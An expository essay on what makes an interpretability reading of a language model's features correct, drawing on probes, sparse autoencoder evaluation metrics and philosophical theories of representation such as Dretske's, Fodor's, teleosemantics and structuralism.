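# What a successful interpretability reading of a model's internal state must establish

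## Features, concepts and what "true of the world" can mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, and training produces a very large collection of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to label them by producing readings of the network. A reading is a claim that a particular internal structure stands for a particular concept, such as "year", "refusal" or "coffee" in a language model (a network that has learned to predict text). People who want to monitor a model for signs of deception, or to change its behaviour by altering its internal states, need these readings to be right.

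There is no agreed account of what makes a reading of a model's internal state correct. It seems natural to require that the label be true, so that a structure labelled "year" responds to years and to nothing else. Some philosophers of science, however, hold that something counts as a representation because the relations within it correspond to relations in the world, as distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground. These proposals are hard to compare because "feature", "represents" and "true" are each used in more than one sense.

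### How a feature gets a concept's name

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation vector for that input. A list of n numbers specifies a point in n-dimensional space, so each input corresponds to a point in that space. Researchers can then compare relations between the points with relations between the things the inputs mention. In an example from Williams (2025), *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the points for the words "country", "town" and "city" may form one cluster, and those for "income", "payment" and "costs" another some distance away.

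Researchers have turned to directions in activation space because single neurons, the individual entries in the list, have mostly been poor units of analysis. A neuron often responds to several things with no evident connection, whereas a direction can draw on many neurons at once. A feature is a direction, or some other structure in activation space, that researchers treat as one unit of what the network encodes. If φ is the direction and h(x) is the activation vector for an input x, the number φ · h(x) roughly measures how active the feature is. One explanation of why directions might work better than neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes many more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions at nearly right angles to one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that this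 is still a hypothesis and that some of what networks encode does not look like a single direction.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from activation vectors. They start with a concept they already have, such as "year". They feed the network sentences about dated events, record the activation vectors and fit a function, often just a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant, that outputs the date. If the function does well on events it was not trained on, the date is decodable from that layer. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case of refusal, where a model declines a request. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not yet the stronger claim that the model represents refusal there.

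Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder need no concept at the start. The sparse autoencoder is a second network with two parts. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, penalises the use of many or large entries. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z has its own direction in the original space, so the procedure re-expresses an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

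These directions are unlabeled. To label one, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what the inputs have in common, and they increasingly automate this step. They can then test the resulting description by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Joshi and colleagues point out that a description that passes this test distinguishes the contexts that activate the feature from those that do not, but does not show what the feature does in the network's computation. They also cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found that automatic descriptions can score well even on random structure. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), whose title suggests how a plausible label can be wrong, treats the relation between such features and human concepts as an open question.

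To test whether a feature has any effect, researchers can intervene by changing an internal state while the network runs and observing what changes downstream. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave the language model OLMo2-7B openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether it continued in the past tense ("was") or in the present or future ("is", "will"). They then searched for a single direction whose value, when copied from a run with one year into a run with another, would change the tense to suit the year it was copied from. They found such a direction in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year. The same search failed in a network with random weights, and a randomly chosen direction did not work either. Copying values from a prompt such as "In summary there" also failed to produce the effect.

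An intervention provides better evidence than a probe because it tests what the network does with the state. But it supports claims only about the prompts researchers tried, and Barez and colleagues caution that even if a direction can be used to steer a model on a concept, other structures in the model may also be tied to that concept.

### Vehicle and content

Researchers define "feature" differently. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is a subspace (a direction, or a plane or larger flat region spanned by several directions), and showing that it means anything requires further evidence. For Barez and colleagues, a feature corresponds to a concept, and its activation must both predict the presence or expression of that concept and be causally relevant to it. An arbitrary direction therefore counts as a feature only under Joshi and colleagues' definition.

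More confusingly, papers differ on where features are. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines them as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts, which puts them inside the network. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a feature is a pattern in the input data that some layer encodes, and the direction that encodes it is called the "feature vector". A single paper can use the word both ways, and the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two of the field's founding papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that features "are connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features belong to the dog. Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, mostly used the word for properties such as the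 colour red, but sometimes for the neurons or directions that detect them.

Philosophers of mind commonly distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. On a paper map, the vehicles are lines and patches of ink, and the content is the layout of the land. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the distinction to interpretability researchers partly because it separates two questions. One is whether a model represents facts about its user or only facts about words. The other is whether single neurons or directions do the representing, and in which layer. A researcher can have a good answer to either question without answering the other. It is clearest to use "feature" only for the vehicle and to treat the concept in its label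 as a hypothesis about its content.

Williams and colleagues, following the philosopher David Chalmers, note that a network might represent objects, properties and relations, but also whole propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A proposition is true or false by itself, whereas a concept such as "year" can only be true *of* something. The requirement that a feature's concept be "true" is unclear largely because it omits what the concept must be true of. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they allow that networks may have concepts that people have no words for.

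### The network's representation and the researcher's

An interpretability reading, such as the claim that a direction in a language model represents the year, involves two representations. The network's internal state may represent something in the world, such as the date of an event, and the reading represents the network. A representation's target is the part of the world it is about. The target of the internal state is therefore the event, and the target of the reading is the internal state, along with whatever content it has.

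Whether a model's internal state is accurate about the world is independent of whether a researcher reads that state correctly. Suppose a language model has learned a wrong date, and its internal state places an event of 1940 at around 1980. A researcher who reads the state as placing the event at about 1980 has read it correctly and learned something useful about the model. Another researcher might read the same state as encoding how often the event appears in newspapers. If that is wrong, the reading is false of the model, however accurate the model may be about history. Because a true reading can report a false representation, any account that counts a reading as wrong whenever the model is wrong confuses these two kinds of error.

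Philosophers of science write mainly about models that people build and use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), many contributors to this literature think that what a model represents depends on its users' intentions and purposes. Philosophers of mind write about brain states, which have no outside user, and look for facts about the organism that fix what those states represent. A reading of a network is a model that people build and use, but the feature it describes resembles a brain state, and the only candidate for the feature's user is the rest of the network. An argument about what the reading represents therefore does not necessarily apply to the feature, or the reverse.

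### Four things that "the concept is true" can mean

"True of the world" can mean, first, that the concept has instances. The concept of a year does, but the concept of phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed escaped from burning things, does not. Philosophers of science often discuss models of phlogiston and the ether because they seem to represent something even though their targets do not exist. A language model trained on a lot of eighteenth-century chemistry might well have a feature for phlogiston. "Phlogiston" could still be the right name for that feature, since no concept that has instances would describe what the feature was for.

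A different claim is that the concept applies on this occasion, meaning that the input now activating the feature contains an instance of the concept. The experiments on OLMo2-7B include a case where this claim is false. Besides swapping values between dates, van Adrichem and colleagues copied values from prompts with four-digit numbers that were not dates in context. In early layers, these swaps changed the tense as predicted more than 90% of the time, so the network was treating a quantity, or some other number, as it treats a year. "Year" was false of those inputs, although it was true of all the prompts that contained a date.

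A stronger requirement, which is harder to check, is that the concept applies to every input that activates the feature. In the early layers of OLMo2-7B, "year" fails this test, and "number that looks like a year" does better. Researchers usually choose a label from the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. This gives only patchy evidence that the label fits the whole range, because inputs that activate the feature more weakly may differ in kind. One can relax the requirement to most of the range, or to the kind of text on which the network was trained. Under either version, some misfires no longer count against the label, but others still do.

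These three senses all concern the concept and the things it might apply to. The remaining sense concerns the reading itself, for example whether "this feature stands for years" is a true statement about the network. Interpretability researchers are trying to establish this kind of truth, and the other senses matter to the extent that they bear on it. The phlogiston case suggests that a reading can be true even when its concept has no instances. A reading can also be false even when its concept applies to every input that activates the feature. If all those inputs contain a year in figures, "year" and "four-digit numeral" both apply to all of them, so the inputs cannot settle which one the feature stands for. Much of the disagreement in this area depends on whether a concept must apply to every activating input for the reading to be true.

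A language model's inputs are texts, so the mention of an event can activate a feature whether the event happened a century ago or never happened. "True of the world" can therefore mean true of the event, or true only of the words. Williams raises the possibility that an internal pattern matches the order of events because both match some pattern in text, and that the textual pattern explains the model's behaviour.

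### Preserving a structure

Mirroring can be defined exactly. In logic, a structure is a set of items with some relations among them. It depends only on which items stand in which relation, not on what the items and relations are. A structural correspondence is a mapping from internal states to items in some domain that preserves a pattern of relations.

The middle column shows a network's hypothetical activations along one direction as it reads about four events, dated 1900, 1940, 1980 and 2020.

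| Event | Activation | Activation with the middle two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1940 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1980 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2020 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each activation can be mapped to the event that produced it. No two activations go to the same event, and no event is left out. One activation is lower than another exactly when its event is earlier, and this holds for all six pairs. A one-to-one mapping that preserves relations in both directions is an isomorphism, and this one is an isomorphism with respect to order only. It does not preserve distance, because the events are always 40 years apart, while the activations rise by 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.3. The first two gaps are therefore equal for the events but not for the activations.

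A homomorphism is a weaker condition. It can merge items, and it needs to preserve relations in only one direction. For example, it can map the same four activations to two periods, with 0.1 and 0.3 going to "before 1950" and 0.6 and 0.9 going to "after 1950". Whenever one activation is no higher than another, its period is no later than the other's. The converse fails. The period of 0.3 is no later than that of 0.1, because they share a period, but 0.3 is higher. A person who knew only the period could not recover the activation. Many useful representations merge items in this way, such as a map that shows each town as a dot and so merges all its streets.

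The example is a toy version of a real finding. Williams describes work in which Gurnee and Tegmark applied linear probes to the language models LLaMA-2 and Pythia. Along certain dimensions, the activity produced by a prompt about an event fell between the activity for earlier events and the activity for later ones. It is less clear how far real models preserve distance as well as order. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, had twelve language models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. The larger models tended to rate two years a fixed interval apart as more alike the further the pair was from about 2025. The researchers also averaged the activations of the thousand neurons that were most selective for years over plain numbers. In several models, the average was lowest at one year and rose towards both the past and the future. A past year and a future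 year can therefore have the same average, so the average does not preserve order. It preserves something like distance from the present, in compressed form, and "year" would be a rather loose name for that.

In the last column of the table, the middle two activations are swapped, so the event of 1940 produces 0.6 and the event of 1980 produces 0.3. Five of the six pairs of events are still in order, but the pair of 1940 and 1980 is reversed, so the mapping is no longer an isomorphism or a homomorphism with respect to order. Assigning 0.3 to 1940 and 0.6 to 1980 would restore the match, but the mapping would then ignore which event produced which activation. Researchers who look for such an axis usually report a graded measure. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how models arrange the years from 1990 to 2024, uses R², the share of variation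 that a straight line accounts for. In the four-event example, R² is 0.99 before the swap and 0.60 after it.

The direction may now represent years badly, or it may have stopped representing them. The difference matters because misrepresentation is a kind of representation. A map with two towns swapped is still a map of the country, unlike a coffee stain. Most philosophers of scientific representation think any theory of it must allow for misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a serious difficulty for the simplest structural theory, on which a model represents a target if and only if the two are isomorphic. On that theory, a model with a single transposition doesn't represent its target at all. Counting correctly ordered pairs does not obviously rescue the theory. If the four activations were assigned at random, three of the six pairs would be in order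 on average, and one arrangement in six would have at least five in order. With thousands of events, it would be very unlikely for five-sixths of the pairs to be in order by chance, but we would still need to explain why a score that high makes for representation when a lower one does not.

Four positions differ on what makes a reading right. Under the accuracy requirement, a concept belongs to a feature only if it is true of what the feature responds to, so one has to check whether "year", or a more exact concept such as "later date", is true of the inputs that produced those activations. Under the structural view, matching relations are enough, and the swapped direction represents dates to the extent that the view's defenders accept an imperfect match. The use view also requires the network to use the match, or the information the feature carries, in a way that explains its success at some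 task, for instance by relying on the activation to choose a tense. Under the inferential view, a reading is right when it supports justified inferences by the people doing the reading, such as a researcher's inference from two activations to which event came first.

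## The view that the concept must be true of what the feature responds to

The accuracy requirement matters in practice. If a company sounds an alarm whenever a feature labelled "deception" becomes active in a model, the alarm is useful only if the model is usually deceiving someone when it goes off. The requirement also makes readings easy to refute. If a researcher claims that a feature stands for years, and half of what activates it turns out to be prices, that counts against the claim whatever the researcher had in mind.

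### Information that cannot be false

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain how physical states can be about anything without first assuming a mind that interprets them. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defined the information in a signal by a conditional probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

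Here s is an object or situation, F is a property, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The inequality ensures that the signal adds something to k. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of this, given the reading, is 1. So no signal can carry the information that s is F unless s is F. Dretske holds that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. The probability must also rest on a lawful dependence. A thermometer's reading does not depend on the temperature in the room next door, so it carries no information about that room, even if both rooms happen to be equally warm.

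For a feature, r is the feature being active, and F is the concept in its label. A feature labeled "dog" carries the information that a dog is present only if it is never active without a dog.

Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than 0.9. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F (probability 0.91) and the information that s is G (also 0.91) without carrying the information that s is both, since the joint probability could be as low as 0.82. Second, information could be lost along a chain. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable, even though each link meets the threshold. Interpretability researchers rely on chains like this when they trace a computation from feature to feature across layers, so labels that are each right nine times in ten may not support a conclusion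 about the whole path. Third, high probability is not enough for knowledge, since someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know that it is red before looking.

One objection is that hardly anything has a probability of 1. Dretske answered that we always reckon these probabilities against conditions that we hold fixed, which he called channel conditions. The spring in a voltmeter could snap, but we ignore that when we read the voltage from the needle. He conceded that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic. That choice can matter a lot for a feature. In its early layers, OLMo2-7B treats some four-digit numbers that are not dates as it treats years. If we hold fixed that the text is about dated events, an activation there may well carry the information that the text mentions a year. If we don't, it carries no such information. Two researchers who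 hold different conditions fixed could therefore agree about every activation and still disagree about what information the feature carries.

### How much of this anyone defends

Dretske thought that a representation can be false. A patch of blue ink on a map means water because map-makers use blue to carry that information, and it still means water where the map-maker got it wrong. Similarly, a child who learns what a bird is from examples and correction develops an internal structure whose role is to respond to the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane later triggers that structure, the child has misrepresented the aeroplane as a bird.

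In its strongest form, the accuracy requirement says that a concept belongs to a feature only if it is true of every input that activates the feature. Nobody seems to defend this. Dretske comes closest, but he required truth only of information, not of the representations that develop from it. The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought even that was too strict. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, he called Dretske's demand for a probability of 1 a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan.

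Writers on neural networks usually want a feature to activate on most instances of its concept and on little else. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, holds that part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. He adds that most representation is only approximate. His first condition is roughly the converse of Dretske's. A feature that activated on one dog photograph in a thousand, and on nothing else, would carry the information that a dog was present, but it would not reliably activate on dogs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, want a label to approximate the whole function from inputs to activations, describing which inputs activate a unit strongly and which do not.

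### Matching features to labelled examples

Several common methods build in some version of the requirement. Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection in 2017 to find concepts in single units of image classifiers. People first mark the regions of many images that show a concept, such as an aeroplane or grass. Researchers then compare those regions with the regions where a unit is most active. The score, called intersection over union (IoU), is the area where the two sets of regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is high enough.

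Freiesleben finds the details much less impressive than the idea. The threshold for a match was an IoU of 0.04, and the best example that Bau and colleagues showed reached about 0.30. If the two regions are the same size, only about 8% of each overlaps the other at an IoU of 0.04, and about 46% at 0.30. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In follow-up work, removing units reduced performance on the associated classes by only around 8% on average, although one class lost 50%. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the units do not represent the concepts they match.

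Probes rely more directly on the truth of a concept, since a high score for a "year" probe means that its output is usually true of the events in the prompts. In a related method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a researcher supplies examples of a concept and random counterexamples, then finds the flat boundary that best separates their activation vectors. The researcher takes the direction perpendicular to this boundary as the concept's direction. Researchers use control tasks to address the separate problem of whether a probe would do nearly as well with arbitrary labels.

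*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023), a philosophical review, argues that such methods all specify or recognise concepts through instances, and that instances do not settle what a concept means. Network dissection can choose only among the concepts that someone has marked in the images, so even the best match may be a poor one. Letting people inspect the images freely does not solve this, because where they see a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Freiesleben makes a similar point about TCAV. If the basketballs are the only orange things in the examples, the direction for "basketball" may instead be a direction for "orange".

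Räz still thinks these methods provide evidence that networks learn non-trivial relations between concepts, and he recommends combining the methods and using synthetic datasets. Freiesleben is more sceptical, mainly because a unit can activate along with a concept without serving any of the concept's functions. Neither objection is a reason to accept a label that is false of the inputs.

### Scoring a label as a prediction

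An automatically written label can fail to predict a feature's activity in two ways. It can apply where the feature is inactive, or it can miss inputs where the feature is active. Two ratios measure these failures:

precision = (inputs where the label applies and the feature is active) / (inputs where the label applies)

recall = (inputs where the label applies and the feature is active) / (inputs where the feature is active)

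Recall is the probability that the concept applies given that the feature is active, which Dretske sets at 1. This definition treats the label as a predictor of the feature. If the feature is instead treated as a detector of the concept, the terms "precision" and "recall" swap, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses.

A hypothetical feature in an image network is active on 80 of 10,000 photographs, 48 of dogs and 32 of foxes at dusk. The full set contains 50 photographs of dogs, 32 of foxes at dusk and 4,000 of animals of all kinds.

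| Label | Photographs it applies to | Of those, feature active | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 50 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Animal | 4,000 | 80 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Dog or fox at dusk | 82 | 80 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The label "dog" has high precision and low recall. The feature is almost always active when the photograph shows a dog, but 40% of its activations are on photographs without dogs. The label "animal" has high recall but low precision, because it covers most of the activations but also applies to many photographs on which the feature is inactive.

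Accuracy, the share of photographs for which the label predicts correctly, would be of little use here because a label that applied to nothing would be right 99.2% of the time, compared with 99.7% for "dog". *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns against mean accuracy for this reason and uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Another common measure is AUROC, the probability that a label ranks a random activating input above a random inactive one, counting ties as half. "Dog" and "animal" both score 0.80 on this measure, although "animal" would be a very poor guide to the feature.

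Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 such measures penalize concepts that are too narrow or too broad. They took a correct concept for a unit and either removed half of its positive labels at random or doubled their number by adding random ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. F1, IoU, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Recall never fell when they added labels, and AUROC fell noticeably for only 59% of units. Most of the failures came from units that are rarely active, as sparse autoencoder features are by design.

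The choice of test examples also matters, because a sample that is half activating makes broad labels look more precise than they are. Suppose we test "animal" on 50 activating photographs and 50 random inactive ones. The label wrongly covers about 20 of the inactive ones, and its precision rises from 0.02 to about 0.72.

### How well current labels predict activation

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports average precision of 0.85, recall of 0.64, F1 of 0.70 and accuracy of 0.74. The paper attributes the lower recall to the labels being based on the strongest activations, so they often missed the weaker ones in the test. On Dretske's definition, a typical feature in this study would not carry the information in its label, because the label does not apply to about a third of the feature's activations. The precision may also be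 optimistic, because the averages suggest that about half of the test items activated the feature, a far higher share than a sparse feature would have in ordinary text.

More recent tests try to make the negatives harder. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models each write feature labels based on the strongest activations and on examples from each quarter of the activation range. Each model then uses the other's labels to predict when the features are active. For each feature, the test uses up to 50 activating examples, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 more inactive ones that activate a feature with a similar direction. An overly broad label will tend to apply to these last examples, so they help compensate for the weakness of AUROC, the measure the paper reports.

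*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) requires a label to predict how strongly a feature activates, not just whether it does. A model reads the label and predicts which band of activation strength each of 50 documents came from, and the score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual bands. Rank correlation performed very poorly in Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison, largely because most of their inputs neither activated the unit nor contained the concept. Sampling across bands avoids that problem, but it hides how rarely the feature is active.

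Another way to test a label is to write new text that fits it and see whether the feature activates. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses both kinds of test and notes that they have opposite biases. Generating new examples tests precision, so it penalises broad labels but not slightly narrow ones. Matching known activating examples tests recall, so it does the reverse.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels. A poor score on a test that uses labels can mean that the label is bad or that the feature activates inconsistently, and they wanted to measure only the second. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 snippets that activate it and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They applied this method to a sparse autoencoder with about a million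 features, trained on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

The new texts seem to have been fair tests. Annotators who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a general feature such as "math" may stay inactive when a more specific one such as "algebra" is active.

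The 82 features are about 6% of the 1,347 that remained after Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. At the largest size, these exclusions removed 79% of features, so the figures describe the common and probably simpler ones.

A feature with low sensitivity can satisfy the accuracy requirement. If a feature is active on one in five harmful requests and on nothing else, "harmful request" is true of everything it responds to. But an alarm based on it would miss four in five harmful requests. To work as an alarm, the feature must also respond to most of what the concept is true of.

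All of these scores concern the inputs that activate a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, distinguishes labels that predict what activates a feature from labels that predict what the feature contributes to the model's output. It also warns of descriptive collision, in which one label fits several unrelated features equally well.

### Dogs, and foxes at dusk

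In the table above, "dog or fox at dusk" scores better than "dog" on every measure. Yet it seems natural to say that the feature stands for dogs and that the network sometimes mistakes a fox for one. If a feature's content is whatever activates it, then this feature's content is "dog or fox at dusk" and its response to the fox is correct. We could explain away any error like this, by adding the inputs that caused it to the label. Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form, the disjunction problem, in 1984, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports that there is still no agreed solution.

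Sometimes the disjunctive label is the right one. Some units in image networks respond to both cats and cars, and nobody wants to say that such a unit represents cats and misrepresents cars as cats. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a label that names only one of several such concepts as too narrow. But their scoring would also treat a label that leaves out the fox as too narrow. A procedure that scores labels only by how well they predict activations will always favor a label under which the feature never misrepresents anything.

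One could say that only what activates the feature in normal conditions, such as good light, counts towards its content. Fodor replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even if the state means "dog" in good light, we still need a reason to say that it means "dog" at dusk, rather than "dog or fox". Dretske's channel conditions raise the same problem, and choosing them to make the label true would beg the question.

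### Whether training gives a feature a function

Teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, holds that a state represents what it has the function of tracking. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that fire when dogs are near and make the rabbits freeze. These rabbits survive more often, and their offspring inherit the neurons. The neurons then have the function of registering dogs, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, and they misfire when a fox sets them off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such theories explain the difference between correct and incorrect representation in terms of the difference between working properly and malfunctioning.

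Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, argues that teleological theories have the advantage of explaining unreliable representation as well as error. An alarm that mostly responds to harmless shadows may still have the function of detecting predators, if the animals that had it survived because of the few times it was right. The correct label for a feature could then have very low recall, accounting for few of the feature's activations, and a search for the label that best predicts activation would reject it.

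A common objection is that functions are indeterminate. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this the main difficulty for the approach. The rabbits would have done just as well with neurons for things that look like dogs as with neurons for dogs, and it is not obvious that natural selection favoured one over the other.

Training plausibly gives some network features functions. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a measure of its error on training examples. This resembles a child's learning more than evolution, because there is no population of competing networks. Dretske's theory relies on learning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections that Fodor made to it. One is that there is no principled point at which learning ends and mistakes begin. That is less of a problem for a network, since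 its developers usually stop changing the weights on a definite date. The other is that a fox at dusk would have triggered the child's state even during the lessons, so we might as well say that the child learned "dog or fox". Replying that the teacher meant dogs would rely on the content of the teacher's thoughts, which the theory was supposed to explain.

For an image classifier, the training record may provide a better answer. Suppose the training set included foxes at dusk with the label "fox". Each time the feature responded to one and raised the score for "dog", the loss went up and gradient descent pushed against that response. We can then say that training was correcting a mistake, even if it ended before the correction was complete. People supplied the labels, but the correction depended only on the labels themselves, not on what anyone meant by them. If the training set contained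 no foxes at dusk, nothing pushed the response in either direction, and we cannot tell from the record whether it is an error.

This account is harder to apply to language models, because the loss in their initial training compares the model's predictions with the next piece of text rather than with actual dogs. Training could give a feature the function of tracking whatever in the text helped with those predictions, which might be mentions of dogs or some pattern of words that usually accompanies them. Some features may have made no difference to the loss, and on this account they would have no function.

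Sparse autoencoder features raise a further problem because, as Tian and colleagues note, they are learned approximations of a model and not parts of it. Training the autoencoder gives their directions at most a function in reconstructing the model's activations. Such a direction can have the function of tracking dogs only if the original model's training shaped the model to use something close to it, and label scores are not evidence that this happened.

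### Fodor's alternative

Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory makes no appeal to history. It holds that a state means "dog" if dogs cause it as a matter of law and anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do. A fox, for example, causes the state because it looks like a dog. If dogs stopped causing the state, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause it if foxes stopped. Fodor also required the dependence to hold at a single time, so it does not matter which connection came first.

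One could try this on a network by altering it so that dogs no longer activated the feature, then checking whether foxes at dusk still did. The result would depend on the alteration. Dogs activate the feature through earlier features, such as those for fur and snouts, and cutting those would also stop the response to foxes. A more selective edit might remove the response to dogs in daylight but not to foxes at dusk. To apply the theory, we would have to know which of these edits breaks the law that dogs cause the state, and Fodor's conditions do not specify this.

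The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another objection, from Adams and Aizawa. A well-placed microelectrode could produce the brain state directly, even if dogs could not. The state would then have a cause that does not depend on dogs, so Fodor's theory would no longer imply that it meant "dog". Such causes are unusual in brains, but interpretability researchers routinely introduce them in networks by setting features directly. To keep the theory, its defenders would need a reason to discount those causes that does not already assume what the feature means.

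## The view that matching structure is enough

Causal accounts such as Fodor's define what each feature represents by what activates it. The structural view instead assigns content to many internal states together, based on how they relate to one another. An activation of 0.3 has no content alone, but it falls above the activations for earlier events and below those for later ones. On this view, the pattern of activations represents dates because dates form a matching pattern.

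The view that matching structure is enough is attractive for language models, whose inputs and outputs are text. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system with access only to text could not represent the things that words refer to. Williams points out that their argument is strongest if content can come only from causal or informational links to those things. Two patterns can match without any such link, so a structural account seems to explain how a system with access only to text could represent things in the world.

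### Structures and the mappings between them

The philosophical version of the view grew out of the semantic view of theories, which holds that a scientific theory is a collection of models. Most of its defenders took these models to be structures in the logician's sense. A structure is a pair

S = ⟨U, R⟩

where U, the domain, is a non-empty set of objects and R is a collection of relations on them. A relation is nothing more than the set of pairs (or longer sequences) of objects between which it holds. In the earlier example, U contains the four activations, and "lower than" is a set of six pairs, such as (0.1, 0.3). In this notation, an isomorphism f from one structure to another satisfies

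(x, y) ∈ R if and only if (f(x), f(y)) ∈ R′

where R′ is the corresponding relation in the second structure.

Hardly anyone has explicitly defended the simplest structural theory, which equates representation with isomorphism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an extrapolation from what supporters of the semantic view wrote when representation was not their main concern. Philosophers who kept the general idea have mostly replaced isomorphism with weaker mappings to address different problems.

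Bartels proposed homomorphism instead of isomorphism. An isomorphism requires the model to have exactly as many objects as the target, so a model could never leave anything out or group things together. A homomorphism allows both because the function need not be one-to-one or onto, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on scientific representation.

Van Fraassen considered models that contain more than anyone can observe. He required the structures in measurement reports to match only part of such a model, which he called an empirical substructure. A mapping that matches one structure exactly to part of a larger one is called an embedding. The idea suits neural networks because the order of events might embed in a single direction of an activation space with thousands of dimensions, even though most of what happens in that space has nothing to do with dates.

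Da Costa, French and Bueno developed partial isomorphism to allow for idealisation and ignorance. Physicists sometimes model a gas as a collection of billiard balls. The mass and velocity of the balls stand for the mass and velocity of the atoms, and their colour stands for nothing. Nobody may know yet whether some of the balls' other properties have counterparts in the gas. For each relation, a partial structure therefore sorts pairs of objects into those for which the relation holds, those for which it fails, and those for which it is undefined. A partial isomorphism between two such structures matches the pairs for which a relation holds in one with the pairs for which the corresponding relation holds in the other, and does the same for the pairs for which it fails. If nothing is undefined, it is an ordinary isomorphism. A researcher who has tested a feature only on events since 1900 could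 leave its response to medieval events undefined.

These proposals all concern how a representation works and leave open how much it can tell us. Thomson-Jones, in *Structuralism About Scientific Representation*, calls the claim that scientists represent by means of structure "vehicle structuralism", and the claim that their representations tell us only about structure "content structuralism". Someone who accepts content structuralism about features should hesitate to label one "year", because the pattern shows only that the feature orders some things, and many things besides years come in an order.

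### Reasoning from one structure to another

Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *Models and Representation*, hold that any theory of representation must explain how people learn about a target by studying something else in its place. Swoyer called this surrogative reasoning. It distinguishes models from words, since people can learn about Paris by measuring a map of it but not by counting the letters in its name.

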